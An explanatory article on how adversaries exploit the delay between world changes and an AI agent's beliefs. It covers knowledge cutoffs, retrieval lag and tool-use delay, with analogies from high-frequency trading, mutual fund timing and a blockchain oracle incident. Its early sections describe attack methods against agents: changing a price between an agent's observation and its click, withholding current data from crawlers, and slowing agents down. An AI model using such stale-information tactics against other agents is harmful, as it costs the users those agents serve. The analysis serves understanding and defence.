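# How adversaries exploit the gap between world events and an AI system's updated beliefs

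## What does it mean for an AI system's beliefs to lag behind the world?

An AI system acts on what it learned, looked up or observed earlier, and the world may have changed since. Suppose a user tells a software agent to buy a ticket if the price is at most $600. The agent opens the seller's page, sees $500 and decides to buy. While it works out its next step, the page refreshes and the price rises to $700. The buy button is still in the same place, so the agent clicks it, and the user pays $100 more than their limit.

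*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to test agents that operate web browsers. The agent's logic is sound, since $500 is less than $600, but it relies on a premise that was true a few seconds earlier and no longer is.

Traders have faced this problem for as long as prices have been posted. Whoever hears the news first can trade at a price that someone else has not yet updated, and profit at the slower party's expense. An AI system that buys, sells or approves things on someone's behalf can easily be the slower party. Here, "belief" means whatever a system takes to be true when it acts, regardless of the source, and implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.

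### How an agent gets its information

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Jiang and colleagues describe how a browser agent usually works. It observes the current page, decides what to do given the user's goal, acts on the live page, and observes the result. It repeats these steps until it finishes the task or gives up.

The model acts through tools, which are ordinary software it can call, such as a search engine, a browser or a payment system. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the tool runs it and returns the result as text or an image. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for a model from September 2026, lists web search, file search, a command shell and control of a computer among the available tools.

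Retrieval is tool use that fetches information without changing anything. The system searches the web, a company's document store or its own saved notes, and copies the passages it finds into the model's input. The model can then answer from those passages as well as from its training.

An agent can be out of date for different reasons. The fact may have changed after the model was trained, or the search tool may still be returning the old version. The agent may also have seen the right value but taken too long to act on it.

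### Knowledge cutoff, retrieval lag and tool-use delay

A developer trains a language model on a fixed body of text, and the knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that its models may be unaware of anything later. The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives two dates, the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the older Haiku 4.5, Anthropic puts the reliable date at February 2025, although the training data ran to July of that year. The model has read something about the five months in between, but probably not enough, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

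A model can already be months behind the world on the day it is released. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a June 2026 cutoff, so it started between two and three months behind. The newer models in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 与 Claude Mythos 5.1*, a later Chinese edition of the same page, have the same cutoff, including Fable 5.2. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, OpenAI released that model on 17 November 2026 with a cutoff of 18 May, six months earlier. Google states no cutoff for Gemini 4 Neon, if TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* is right.

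The lag is smallest on the day a model is released, and it grows for as long as customers use the model because the cutoff stays fixed. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when the model's built-in knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. Haiku 4.5 was still in the company's line-up in September 2026, about a year and a half after its reliable cutoff.

Search often fixes this lag, but a search engine typically works from copies of pages that its crawler made earlier, and a document store returns whatever someone last put into it. Retrieval lag is the time between a change in the world and its appearance in those results. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent's search tool an explicit end date that the experimenter can set. In the paper's notation, an ordinary web-search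 agent also has an end date, but it is implicit, and people usually assume that it is today.

Retrieval lag has no standard figure because it varies too much by source. A big news site may show up in search within minutes, while a small shop's returns policy may take weeks. A PDF that an employee uploaded to a company store in 2024 stays the same until somebody replaces it. The agent that Xian and colleagues built could also reject search results as irrelevant and use what the model learned in training instead. That design is sensible, but it means that a gap in the search results can leave the agent relying on training data that is even older.

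The ticket case is an example of the third kind of lag, tool-use delay, which is the time between an agent's observation through a tool and the action it bases on that observation. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program chooses an action, so the page keeps changing. They say planning usually takes seconds, and sometimes longer.

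The delay between observing and acting can be much longer, depending on how much reasoning the user pays for. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model takes about 267 seconds to produce the first word of its answer at the highest effort setting, and 3.3 seconds at the lowest. A busy ticket site can change a price several times in four and a half minutes. The setting that produces more careful reasoning therefore also makes the observation older by the time the agent acts on it.

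Whole tasks take longer than single answers. Artificial Analysis measured 22.2 minutes per task for the same model at maximum effort on its main set of tests, and 3.6 minutes at low effort. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra, down from about 75 for its earlier GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run ambiguous engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of other agents, or even more than a thousand. This last figure comes from the company's own description of its testing, and I would not plan around it as if it were a measurement.

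Tool-use delay is the time between an observation and the action that relies on it. An agent that works for three days but checks the price one second before paying has a tool-use delay of one second. An observation made during a run can't be older than the run itself, so longer runs allow longer delays. For example, an agent might read a price list on Monday and write a plan around it, and a second agent that never saw the list might place the order on Wednesday.

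These delays can be compared with those in financial markets. A stock quote on an electronic exchange may be out of date for millionths of a second before its owner corrects it or someone trades against it. A mutual fund usually computes the value of its shares once a day, so its price can be hours behind the securities it owns. Even the shortest tool-use delay is far longer than the stock quote's, and on the longest runs it can exceed the fund's. A six-month knowledge cutoff is a delay of about sixteen million seconds. Traders need specialised equipment to exploit an outdated stock quote, but an adversary can learn about events after a model's cutoff from a newspaper.

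Most of what a model learned by May is still true in November, so even a wide gap may be of no use to an adversary. An adversary can profit only if something changed during those months that bears on a decision the system will make.

### Stale beliefs and false ones

A stale belief was correct until the world changed, whereas a false belief was wrong from the start. Both can lead an agent to make the same bad purchase, but different checks catch them. Suppose the agent verifies that a price list came from the seller's own server and that nobody has altered it. This check catches a forged list but not last year's genuine one, which no longer applies. Checking the list's age would catch the old list but not one forged this morning.

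Exploiting staleness differs from two better-known attacks, both of which rely on planted text that a defender can look for. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In the other attack, an attacker plants false documents where a system will retrieve them.

The ticket case contains no such text, only a price that changed from $500 to $700. Jiang and colleagues rule out prompt injection and any tampering with the model. Their attacker controls a website that the agent visits, and the site must still work normally for human visitors.

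Some cases are borderline. An attacker might keep an outdated statement in circulation by blocking its correction. This is still staleness, because the statement was once true. An attacker might also invent an event and date it after a model's cutoff. That claim is false from the start, but it depends on the delay, since the model's training data contains nothing about that period that could contradict it.

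### Makers, takers and adverse selection

Economists call the party who posts an offer the maker and the party who accepts it the taker. When the offer's price is out of date, the maker can lose money to takers who know more. Suppose a shop offers an item at $100, and news has since moved its value to either $110 or $90, with equal odds. The shop's price is right on average, but customers who have heard the news buy only when the item is worth $110. The shop loses $10 on each of those sales and makes no offsetting sales when the item is worth $90.

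This is adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed parties to deal with you most often when the deal is bad for you. Small errors in a price list therefore do not cancel out over many transactions.

An AI agent can be a maker or a taker. A customer-service agent that offers refunds under last month's policy is plainly a maker. The ticket buyer has a maker's exposure for the few seconds between deciding to click and the click landing, even though it looks like a taker because it accepts the seller's price. It has stopped checking the price by then, so its decision works much like a standing offer. It will pay whatever the price is when the click lands, and the seller sets that price.

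### Waiting for a gap, predicting it, or lengthening it

Someone who wants to profit from an agent's outdated belief can wait for a gap, predict when one will occur, or lengthen it.

The least demanding approach for an attacker is to wait for a change, notice it before the agent does, and deal with the agent on the old terms. The attacker needs no control over the event or the agent, and may not be breaking any rule. In latency arbitrage, for example, a fast trader accepts a quote before its owner can update it. A reseller could similarly see a venue double its prices and then buy from every booking agent still selling at the old ones. The drawback is that the attacker can't choose which gaps appear or when, and must act before the agent updates or a competitor exploits the gap.

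Many gaps open on a schedule, so adversaries can predict them and rely less on luck. A fund computes its price at a fixed hour, and a company may announce a price rise weeks before it takes effect. Developers also publish their models' knowledge cutoffs. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra. Customers need this date to decide where to add search, but adversaries can also use it to work out which events the model cannot have learned about in training.

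An agent's thinking time is also roughly predictable. The attacker whom Jiang and colleagues describe controls the page and schedules the price change for after the agent looks but before it clicks. Being able to cause the change is a large advantage, but the attacker still needs a decent estimate of how long the agent will take.

An attacker can also lengthen the delay, either by slowing the agent down or by keeping the update from it. Putting a longer page before the buy button might slow the agent down. As for withholding updates, Xian and colleagues note that copyright, paywalls and local policy can all restrict the dates a search tool covers. They have ordinary restrictions in mind, but a seller could do the same on purpose. If the seller puts the current price list behind a login and leaves last year's open to crawlers, search agents will keep finding a genuine but outdated list.

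Lengthening a gap takes more effort than waiting for one, and it is more likely to leave evidence, such as a blocked crawler or a page full of padding. But it can make information older than the defender assumed possible. For example, a system that rechecks prices every hour can fall more than an hour behind if someone interferes with the recheck.

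## How do fast traders profit from out-of-date quotes?

A small group of trading firms makes money even from stock quotes that are out of date for only millionths of a second. The news they trade on is usually public, and anyone who pays for a fast data feed gets it at almost the same moment. The profit goes to the firm whose message the exchange handles first.

### One race, step by step

Suppose a maker offers 1,000 shares at £10.00 on one exchange. This quote sits in the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers, until someone accepts it or the maker cancels it. The same shares trade on a second exchange, where a burst of buying lifts the price to £10.03. Anyone watching both exchanges can see that £10.00 is now too low.

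The maker sends a message to cancel, and at the same time several fast traders send orders to buy at £10.00. According to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), the messages enter a modern exchange through parallel gateways, which check them, and a sequencer merges them into a single line for each stock. The matching engine, the program that carries out trades, works through that line one message at a time.

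If a buy order is at the front, the trader who sent it pays £10,000 for shares that sell elsewhere for about £10,030. The exchange cancels the other buy orders, since no shares remain at that price, and tells the maker that its cancellation came too late. If the maker's cancellation is at the front, no buyer gets the old price. Traders call taking the old quote "sniping".

The news can also come from a different asset. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, traders around the world race to accept old quotes in funds and futures that track the same or similar indices.

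### Why a fast maker still loses

The maker sends one cancellation, while each of its rivals sends a buy order. If ten firms, including the maker, are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. With N equally fast firms, the maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N. Buying better equipment helps the maker only until its rivals buy it too.

Budish, Cramton and Shim blame market design for these profits in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015). Exchanges treat time as continuous and process requests one by one, so someone has to be first even when everyone sees the news at the same instant and reacts equally well. The paper proposes batch auctions, which execute a group of orders together at one price.

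Makers recover these losses from their other customers through the spread, the gap between the price at which they buy and the price at which they sell. If a sniped quote loses L, a fast maker expects to lose L × (N − 1)/N in a race. It also gives up the L/N it could have expected to win by sniping someone else's quote, which brings the total to L. A slow maker never cancels in time, so it loses L in every race, but it gives up nothing because it couldn't have won as a sniper. Both therefore need to earn the same amount from the spread, and in this model faster equipment doesn't make trading cheaper for investors.

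### Linked prices come apart at short intervals

The S&P 500 futures contract and an exchange-traded fund that holds the index's shares should rise and fall together, and over an hour they do. But within a given millisecond, one price has often moved and the other has not yet followed. Budish and colleagues examined millisecond data from exchanges' direct feeds and found that correlations that hold on a human timescale break down completely at high frequency.

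A trader who sees the first price move can predict the second fairly confidently, without needing an opinion about what the shares are worth. Budish and colleagues estimate the profit from this one pair of assets at about $75 million a year. But the estimate covers a trade that researchers already knew how to measure, and it gives little idea of the total across a whole market.

### What failed messages revealed in London

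The total was hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. If five traders try to take a quote and one succeeds, the public record contains only the successful trade. Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which includes the notices sent to traders whose orders or cancellations failed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority obtained the data using its legal powers. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and cover the 350 largest UK companies.

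The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side, with at least one success and one failure. At least one participant had to be trying to take the quote. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. The researchers set that limit by adding 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction they saw from any trader, to the time the exchange took to answer the first message. The limit averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

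The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The smaller companies in the sample averaged 70 a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average margin was 79 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first but went through a slower gateway.

Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 stock but accounted for about 22% of the index's trading volume. The same six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87% of them, as one would expect if they are all about equally fast and the order of arrival is partly luck. Those firms took about 80% of the quotes traded in races but supplied only 42% of them, and slower participants supplied the rest.

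Takers won about 90% of races, and makers cancelled in time in the other 10%. In the first 500 microseconds, the average race had about three attempts to take the quote and 0.4 attempts to cancel it, so in many races the maker hadn't tried to cancel by then.

The average win is worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the taker had lost money one second later. But total race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading volume, or 0.53 if the volume traded in races is excluded. The second figure is equivalent to 53p on a £10,000 trade. Investors outside races paid an effective spread of just over 3 basis points. Dividing 0.53 by that spread gives the paper's estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

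These results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Aquilina and colleagues reran the analysis with fixed windows, and the shortest and longest give very different totals:

| Time allowed between messages | Share of trading volume in races | Profits as a share of all volume | Cut in trading costs if races ended | Worldwide profits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
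| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main method (about 200 on average) | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% | $8.4 billion |

A longer window catches races between firms with unequal equipment, but makes it harder to be sure that two traders were responding to the same news.

### How London became $5 billion a year

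Aquilina and colleagues estimated the worldwide figure by extrapolating from London. Across the 43 days of London data, trading volume explained about 81% of the variation in race profits, with a slope of 0.42 basis points, or $42 for every extra $1 million traded. They applied this rate to the 2018 volumes reported by exchanges around the world (roughly $114 trillion, inferred from their result) and got $4.8 billion. A second version that also accounted for how much prices moved gave $4.7 billion.

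More than half of the total comes from three American exchange groups, whose messages the researchers never examined. The London Stock Exchange's group, which then included the Milan exchange, contributes about $119 million. The calculation assumes that a rate measured in London in 2015 holds everywhere. That could easily be wrong for the United States, where the same stock trades on many more exchanges, so quotes can go out of date in more places.

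The paper acknowledges that it made no adjustment for such differences. The total also excludes futures, currencies, government bonds and options, and adding them would raise it. Some of the volumes may include opening and closing auctions, and removing those would lower it. The London measurement is strong evidence that the practice is common and profitable, but the $5 billion is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

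### Is it a tax, or the way prices become accurate?

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises the usual arguments about high-frequency trading. Defenders argue that it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in, while critics worry that it makes them unstable and favours whoever can afford the equipment.

Defenders of sniping reasonably argue that it removes out-of-date quotes, which are wrong prices, and that the threat of a loss gives market makers a reason to keep their quotes current. Without that threat, makers might update more slowly, and ordinary investors would trade at worse prices.

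The London races were so close that if the winner had not traded, another trader would usually have taken the same quote within about a ten-thousandth of a second. The news was generally visible in some other price already, so the winner's trade added very little information to the market. Investors seem unlikely to benefit from a price that is accurate 10 microseconds sooner.

There is also direct evidence that races cost makers money. Aquilina and colleagues compared what makers earned inside and outside races, after accounting for later price moves. Makers lost money on average in races and made a modest profit elsewhere, and this was true even of the fastest firms. They have to recover those losses, most obviously by widening the spread.

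The accuracy argument is stronger when the winner's lead is longer, because a firm that spots a pattern well before anyone else may be contributing something its rivals would have missed. Aquilina and colleagues accept a grey area between reacting to public news and knowing something others don't. Their method misses races in which the slower firms saw they were too late and sent no message.

Some of the races they counted may not have involved a stale quote. In about 12% of the races counted, the best available price had improved just beforehand, as it would if a large investor's software had posted an unusually attractive offer. Traders would race to accept that offer even without news.

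For the very short races that make up most of the London sample, "tax" seems the better description. Aquilina and colleagues think the tax is too small for households to worry about when they plan their savings, but a 17% cut in trading costs would matter to a large fund. Budish co-wrote both the theory and the London study and has long argued for changing the market's design, so a replication by other researchers would be useful, though it would need message data, which most regulators don't collect.

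### Dark pools that borrow their prices

A dark pool is a private trading venue that doesn't display its orders. Many dark pools take their prices from the public exchanges, typically the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices there. An investor who leaves an order in the pool agrees to trade at whatever that midpoint is. When the public price moves, a fast trader can buy or sell at the old midpoint before the pool updates its price.

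The investor in this case did not set the price and may have no way of knowing it is old. An AI agent that takes its prices from someone else's feed is similarly exposed, because its prices can be out of date even if it made no mistake.

Potential profits from stale reference prices in UK dark pools look modest. An earlier paper by Aquilina, Foley, O'Neill and Ruf, which the London study cites, estimated them at about £4.2 million a year. Races on the UK's public exchanges were worth about £60 million. In the United States, some venues price trades from a consolidated feed that is slower than the exchanges' direct feeds. Ding, Hanna and Hendershott measured how often the two feeds disagreed but could not tell how many of the differences traders could have exploited. The $5 billion estimate excludes dark pools.

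### Crypto prices and the Polymarket bots

Cryptocurrency exchanges have the same problem with linked prices. A trader who wants to turn Bitcoin into Ether can sometimes get more by buying Dogecoin first and exchanging that, because the three prices are slightly inconsistent. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) searched public trading records up to May 2023 for pairs of trades that fit this pattern. They found about 402 million likely cases on Binance, the largest exchange, with total profits of $31.2 million, or about eight cents each. Over the years, the trades got faster and each one earned less, as one would expect with more competitors. The records don't identify traders, so the researchers inferred from timing and quantity which trades belonged together.

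Fast traders found slower quotes to exploit on Polymarket, a prediction market where customers trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In autumn 2025 Polymarket introduced contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher or lower after 15 minutes. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) dates the launch to September, while *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) dates the first trading to 9 October. A tie counts as a rise. If Bitcoin is at its opening price before the contract expires, "up" is worth about 50 cents.

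Suppose that Bitcoin then jumps on Binance, and "up" is now worth 58 cents. Until the makers on Polymarket update their quotes, a bot can buy at 50 cents. It can sell as soon as they do, without waiting for the 15 minutes to end. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, reports that bots bought when the odds were near even and sold moments later. At least one account made thousands of such trades in a month and won nearly all of them. In January 2026 Polymarket began charging takers a fee, with the highest rate near even odds.

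The lag persisted into 2026. *OpenMarket* (Young, 2026) recorded Binance and Polymarket on 54 days between February and May 2026, using one clock to avoid errors between the exchanges' own timestamps. After a large move on Binance, Polymarket's quotes followed with a median delay of 347 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than a typical race in London. This median covers only the 4,272 of about 15,000 moves that a Polymarket quote followed in the right direction within two seconds. Many of the others may have come when the result was already almost certain, so the contract's price didn't need to change.

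Young had set out to make money from these markets and failed. A model with 43 inputs predicted the outcomes slightly less well than Polymarket's prices did, and simulated trading lost money after assumed costs of 1% for fees and 0.5% for worse prices than expected. A lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean there is a profit to be made. This doesn't contradict Chepkova's account, because Young's data begin after the fee took effect, and the simulation held each contract until it paid out, whereas the bots sold within moments.

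Automated traders dominate these contracts. Armani classified the accounts that accepted quotes by how often and how regularly they traded, and found that bots accounted for 62% of volume in the 15-minute contracts, 45% in hourly contracts and 31% in those lasting four hours or more. Blockworks Research's *A Game of Volatility* likewise describes professionals running strategies that depend on speed. A high bot share doesn't prove that the bots were sniping, since a program can trade thousands of times a day for other reasons.

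It is also unclear whether Polymarket's makers are the main losers. According to *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), persistent makers gained $45,300 while retail traders lost $66,700. Over 90% of the makers' profit came when contracts paid out, rather than from earlier trading. Makers also pull back from five-minute contracts that are close to expiring and still too close to call. However, the profit figure covers only makers who kept trading, so it would exclude any that the bots ruined early on.

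Nobody has measured races on Polymarket the way Aquilina and colleagues did in London. Polymarket's blockchain records completed trades and who initiated them, but not failed attempts. The public data feed is a less reliable guide to who initiated a trade. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) tried to infer from the feed whether the buyer or the seller had initiated each trade, and matched the blockchain only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

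Polymarket is now trying to speed up its system. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket's Nex Logs 3.76-Millisecond P99 Order Latency in Tests* (2026), the slowest 1% of cancellations took about 0.63 seconds or more on the existing engine, and a replacement cut that threshold to 3.2 milliseconds in tests. Makers will be able to withdraw old quotes sooner, but takers' orders will also be faster, and each cancellation will still have to compete with several of them. Traders also have more to compete for. *Polymarket launches 15-minute 'Up or Down' contracts for the price of gold* (Roberts, 2026) puts trading in the short crypto contracts at $11 billion by late October 2026, when the company added gold and planned to add shares and currencies.

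### Quote stuffing: making rivals slower

A trader can also gain an advantage by slowing others down. In quote stuffing, a trader sends a flood of orders and cancels them almost at once, with no intention of trading. Rivals who read the exchange's data feed have to process thousands of meaningless updates, while the sender knows which ones to ignore. The flood can also slow the exchange. If the trader sends a real order first and the junk right after it, a maker's cancellation may have to wait behind the junk.

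The second effect follows from processing messages one at a time. Aquilina and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a million messages for one stock arrive at once and the matching engine has to handle them in sequence. Something like this may have happened in the US government bond market on 15 October 2014, when prices swung violently within minutes. Investigators thought a backlog of messages had contributed. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, and that this is a basic source of instability.

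The bond-market episode is evidence that bursts of messages can delay an exchange, but not that anyone caused the delay on purpose. Intent is hard to establish because honest market makers also have to cancel large numbers of quotes whenever the news changes.

Cost also limits the tactic. In 2015 the London Stock Exchange charged 5p a message to traders who sent at least 500 orders for every trade. At that rate a million junk messages would cost £50,000, while the average race was worth about £2. The flood would pay for itself only if it delayed rivals in a great many races or in a single exceptionally valuable one.

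## What goes wrong when a price is refreshed only on a schedule?

A mutual fund computes one price a day and has to deal at that price with everyone who orders in time, so anyone who has followed the day's news has hours to place an order. Unlike a market maker on a stock exchange, the fund can't try to cancel an old price.

### How a fund's price goes out of date

An American mutual fund issues shares to investors and buys them back at the net asset value (NAV) per share. Most funds compute the NAV at 4 pm New York time, when the US stock market closes. If a fund values its Japanese stocks at Tokyo's last closing prices, those prices are roughly 14 hours old by then. London's closing prices are about four and a half hours old.

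If American shares rise sharply during the afternoon, Japanese shares will probably open higher the next morning, but the 4 pm NAV doesn't include that expected rise. An investor who orders at 3:30 pm buys at the old value and can sell the next day, after the NAV has been updated. The industry calls this "market timing", although the trader only needs to notice that the fund's price is too low, rather than forecast the market. A NAV can also be out of date while the market is open, because small companies' shares and some bonds trade so rarely that their latest prices can be hours old.

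The gap was wider before 1968, when most funds dealt at the last NAV they had computed. On a day when the market rose, anyone could still buy at the previous price. Zitzewitz (2003), in *How Widespread is Late Trading in Mutual Funds?*, notes that brokers used the difference to attract customers, and quotes a fund official who regretted "the loss of a good sales tool". The forward-pricing rule of 1968 requires a fund to price each order at the next NAV it computes after receiving the order, but that NAV can still be based on old prices.

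### Who pays for a stale fund price

*How scandal may bilk Mom & Pop* (Sahadi, 2003) gives an example from the Yale finance professor K. Geert Rouwenhorst. Four long-term holders each own one share of a European stock fund. The NAV is $10 a share, so the fund is worth $40. At 2 pm on Monday, news comes out that will raise the value of the fund's stocks by 25% when European trading resumes. If nobody else buys in, each share will be worth $12.50 on Tuesday.

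A timer buys one new share on Monday at $10. On Tuesday the original holdings are worth $50, and the fund also has the timer's $10 in cash, which arrived too late to earn the 25%. The fund's five shares are therefore worth $60, or $12 each. The timer sells and makes a $2 profit, and each of the four original holders has 50 cents less than they would have had without the timer's trade.

The fund sold the timer a share worth $12.50 for $10. The timer makes only $2 because the timer now owns a fifth of the fund and so bears a fifth of its $2.50 loss. In general, if a fund with N shares issues m new ones at a price P when each is worth V, every share loses m(V − P)/(N + m). The loss depends on both how much money the timers invest and how wrong the price is.

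Bad news produces the opposite trade. Imagine five people each own one share priced at $10, and news cuts its true value to $7.50. One of them sells on Monday and takes $10 out of holdings worth $37.50. That leaves $27.50 for the other four, or about $6.88 each. Holders who do nothing lose in both cases, and they are unlikely to notice, because they see only a slightly worse return.

### What timers could earn and what holders lost

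Zitzewitz (2003), in *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, found that investors could earn 35 to 70% a year by trading on these predictable movements in international funds, and 10 to 25% in funds that held small-company shares, high-yield bonds or convertible bonds. To earn these returns, an investor had to move in and out on the right days, and a fund could stop this by turning the investor away.

Dilution, the amount that long-term holders lose to such trades, is the better measure of harm. Zitzewitz estimated it at 56 basis points a year in international funds in 1998–99 and 114 in 2001, or $56 and $114 a year on a $10,000 holding.

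Researchers can estimate dilution from daily records of the money entering and leaving each fund. If a fund takes in $1 million on a day when its price is 1% too low, its existing investors lose about $10,000. Separating the timers' money from ordinary deposits is harder. Zitzewitz's paper on late trading does this by relating each day's net inflow, as a share of the fund's assets, to movements in S&P 500 futures at different times of day. Inflows that follow the market's moves before 4 pm are a sign of timing. Inflows shouldn't follow moves after 4 pm, because the deadline for that day's price has passed.

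### Late trading and the 2003 scandal

Zitzewitz found that money entering funds at the 4 pm price was correlated with market movements between 4 and 9 pm, but not with movements after 9 pm. The most likely explanation is that some investors were placing orders in the evening and still getting the afternoon's price.

Late trading is illegal, whereas market timing is not. A market timer orders before 4 pm and pays the price the rules prescribe, even though it is out of date. A late trader orders after 4 pm and still gets that day's price, when the rules require the next day's. Late trading also works in funds whose prices are accurate at 4 pm. A fund of large American companies has almost no stale prices at that hour, but if important news comes out at 6 pm, a late trader can profit from the 4 pm price.

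Some fund managers knew about the late trades. Others dealt through brokers, who traditionally had extra time after 4 pm to add up the day's orders. Some of those brokers allegedly used that time to add or delete trades.

The practice became a national scandal in September 2003, when New York State filed a complaint against the hedge fund Canary Capital Partners. Regulators alleged that fund companies had let favoured investors trade late, in some cases until 9 pm. These investors often paid for this access, either directly or by leaving extra money, known as "sticky assets", in the manager's high-fee products. The manager collected more fees, while dilution cost the fund's other investors money.

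Zitzewitz found statistically significant evidence of late trading in 39 of 66 fund families. The estimated amount of late trading fell sharply once the investigations began, and it was about three times higher in families that regulators had cited. The difference between cited and other families is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Zitzewitz acknowledges, regulators may have used similar statistics to choose their targets. Late trading cost holders 3.8 basis points a year in international funds and 0.9 in US equity funds, much less than timing did.

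### Why funds were slow to fix it

Funds could have removed the opportunity by adjusting old prices for the day's news, a practice called fair-value pricing. Despite pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, most relied instead on short-term trading fees and on monitoring customers who traded often. In *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, Zitzewitz found that funds with higher expenses and more insiders on their boards were slower to act and took less effective measures. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the people running these funds had different interests from their shareholders.

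The choice of remedy supports the same conclusion. An accurate price removes the opportunity for everyone, but a manager can waive a fee or stop monitoring for a chosen customer. Zitzewitz suggested before the scandal that managers might want to keep that option. Investigations later found that several fund companies had exempted particular investors in return for payment.

### How reliable are the industry-wide totals?

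Newspapers reported that timing cost American investors about $5 billion a year and late trading another $400 million. Zitzewitz had extrapolated both numbers from samples of funds. His late-trading sample covered 48% of the assets in the types of fund studied, and he reached $400 million by assuming that the rest had the same problem.

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked these totals at the time. It pointed out that more than $4.3 billion of the timing estimate came from international funds alone, and that, by Zitzewitz's own account, other economists had published an estimate for those funds that was 100 times smaller. These are fair objections to the total. The commentary is less convincing when it argues that a rise in one country's market doesn't guarantee a rise in another's, since a timer only has to be right on average. Its claim that a fund's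 value depends only on the stocks it holds is wrong, as Rouwenhorst's example shows.

Qian explains in *Stale Prices and the Performance Evaluation of Mutual Funds* that the daily records are also inconsistent, because some funds included all of the current day's deposits in their reported assets, some included only part of them, and some included none. A one-day error matters a great deal when the whole trade can take one night. Zitzewitz corrected for a one-day lag and checked the correction, while Qian used monthly returns and flows instead. Qian's method gave an average dilution of 34 basis points a year in the 20% of funds with the stalest prices, and 7 basis points in the 20% with the freshest.

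Qian's fund categories don't include a separate international group, so these figures don't contradict Zitzewitz's 114 basis points. Together, the results are strong evidence that stale prices cost long-term holders money and that the cost was higher where prices were older, but the $5 billion estimate is much less certain.

### When a lender reads an old price

Lending programs on blockchains also depend on prices that someone else refreshes. Aave, one of the largest, lets a customer deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. The program can't look up market prices, so it reads them from a price oracle, a service that supplies prices from outside the blockchain. Many oracles post a new price only at set intervals or when the market has moved by a set amount. Until then, the program uses the last price as if it were current.

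If the oracle's price is too high, a borrower can take a larger loan than the collateral should allow. Say a program lends up to 80% of the value of the collateral, and a token falls from $100 to $70 while the oracle still reports $100. Someone can buy the token for $70, deposit it, borrow $80 and never repay the loan. The lender is left with $70 of collateral for an $80 debt.

If the price is too low, borrowers lose money instead. When a loan gets too large relative to its collateral, the program lets anyone repay some or all of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more than they repaid. This is called liquidation, and it protects the lender as long as the price is right. An outdated low price makes sound loans look unsafe, and traders who run liquidation bots have an incentive to liquidate them before someone corrects the price.

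### The Aave incident of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, Aave undervalued a token called wstETH by about 2.85% for just over four hours. The token represents ether that its owner has committed to helping run the Ethereum network, and it gains value slowly as it earns rewards. Aave works out its price from an exchange rate that should creep upwards. To stop anyone from inflating that rate, the oracle caps it with a formula:

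maximum rate = stored rate + allowed growth per second × seconds since the stored date

According to the *Post-Mortem* (2026) by Chaos Labs, which operated this part of the oracle, the stored rate was about 1.1572 and had not changed for over a year. Until the cap went wrong, this had done no harm because the rate's date was also old, so the formula added a long period of growth and kept the cap above the real rate.

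Chaos Labs' software then tried to store a newer rate, about 1.2282, with a date seven days in the past. The contract allowed the rate to rise by no more than 3% every three days, so it accepted only 1.1919. It did not limit the date, so it stored the new one unchanged. The formula now added one week's growth to a rate that was about a year out of date, which produced a cap of 1.1939. The real rate, about 1.229, was above the cap, so Aave used the cap instead.

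The update had put a recent date on an old number, so checking the age of the data would not have caught the problem.

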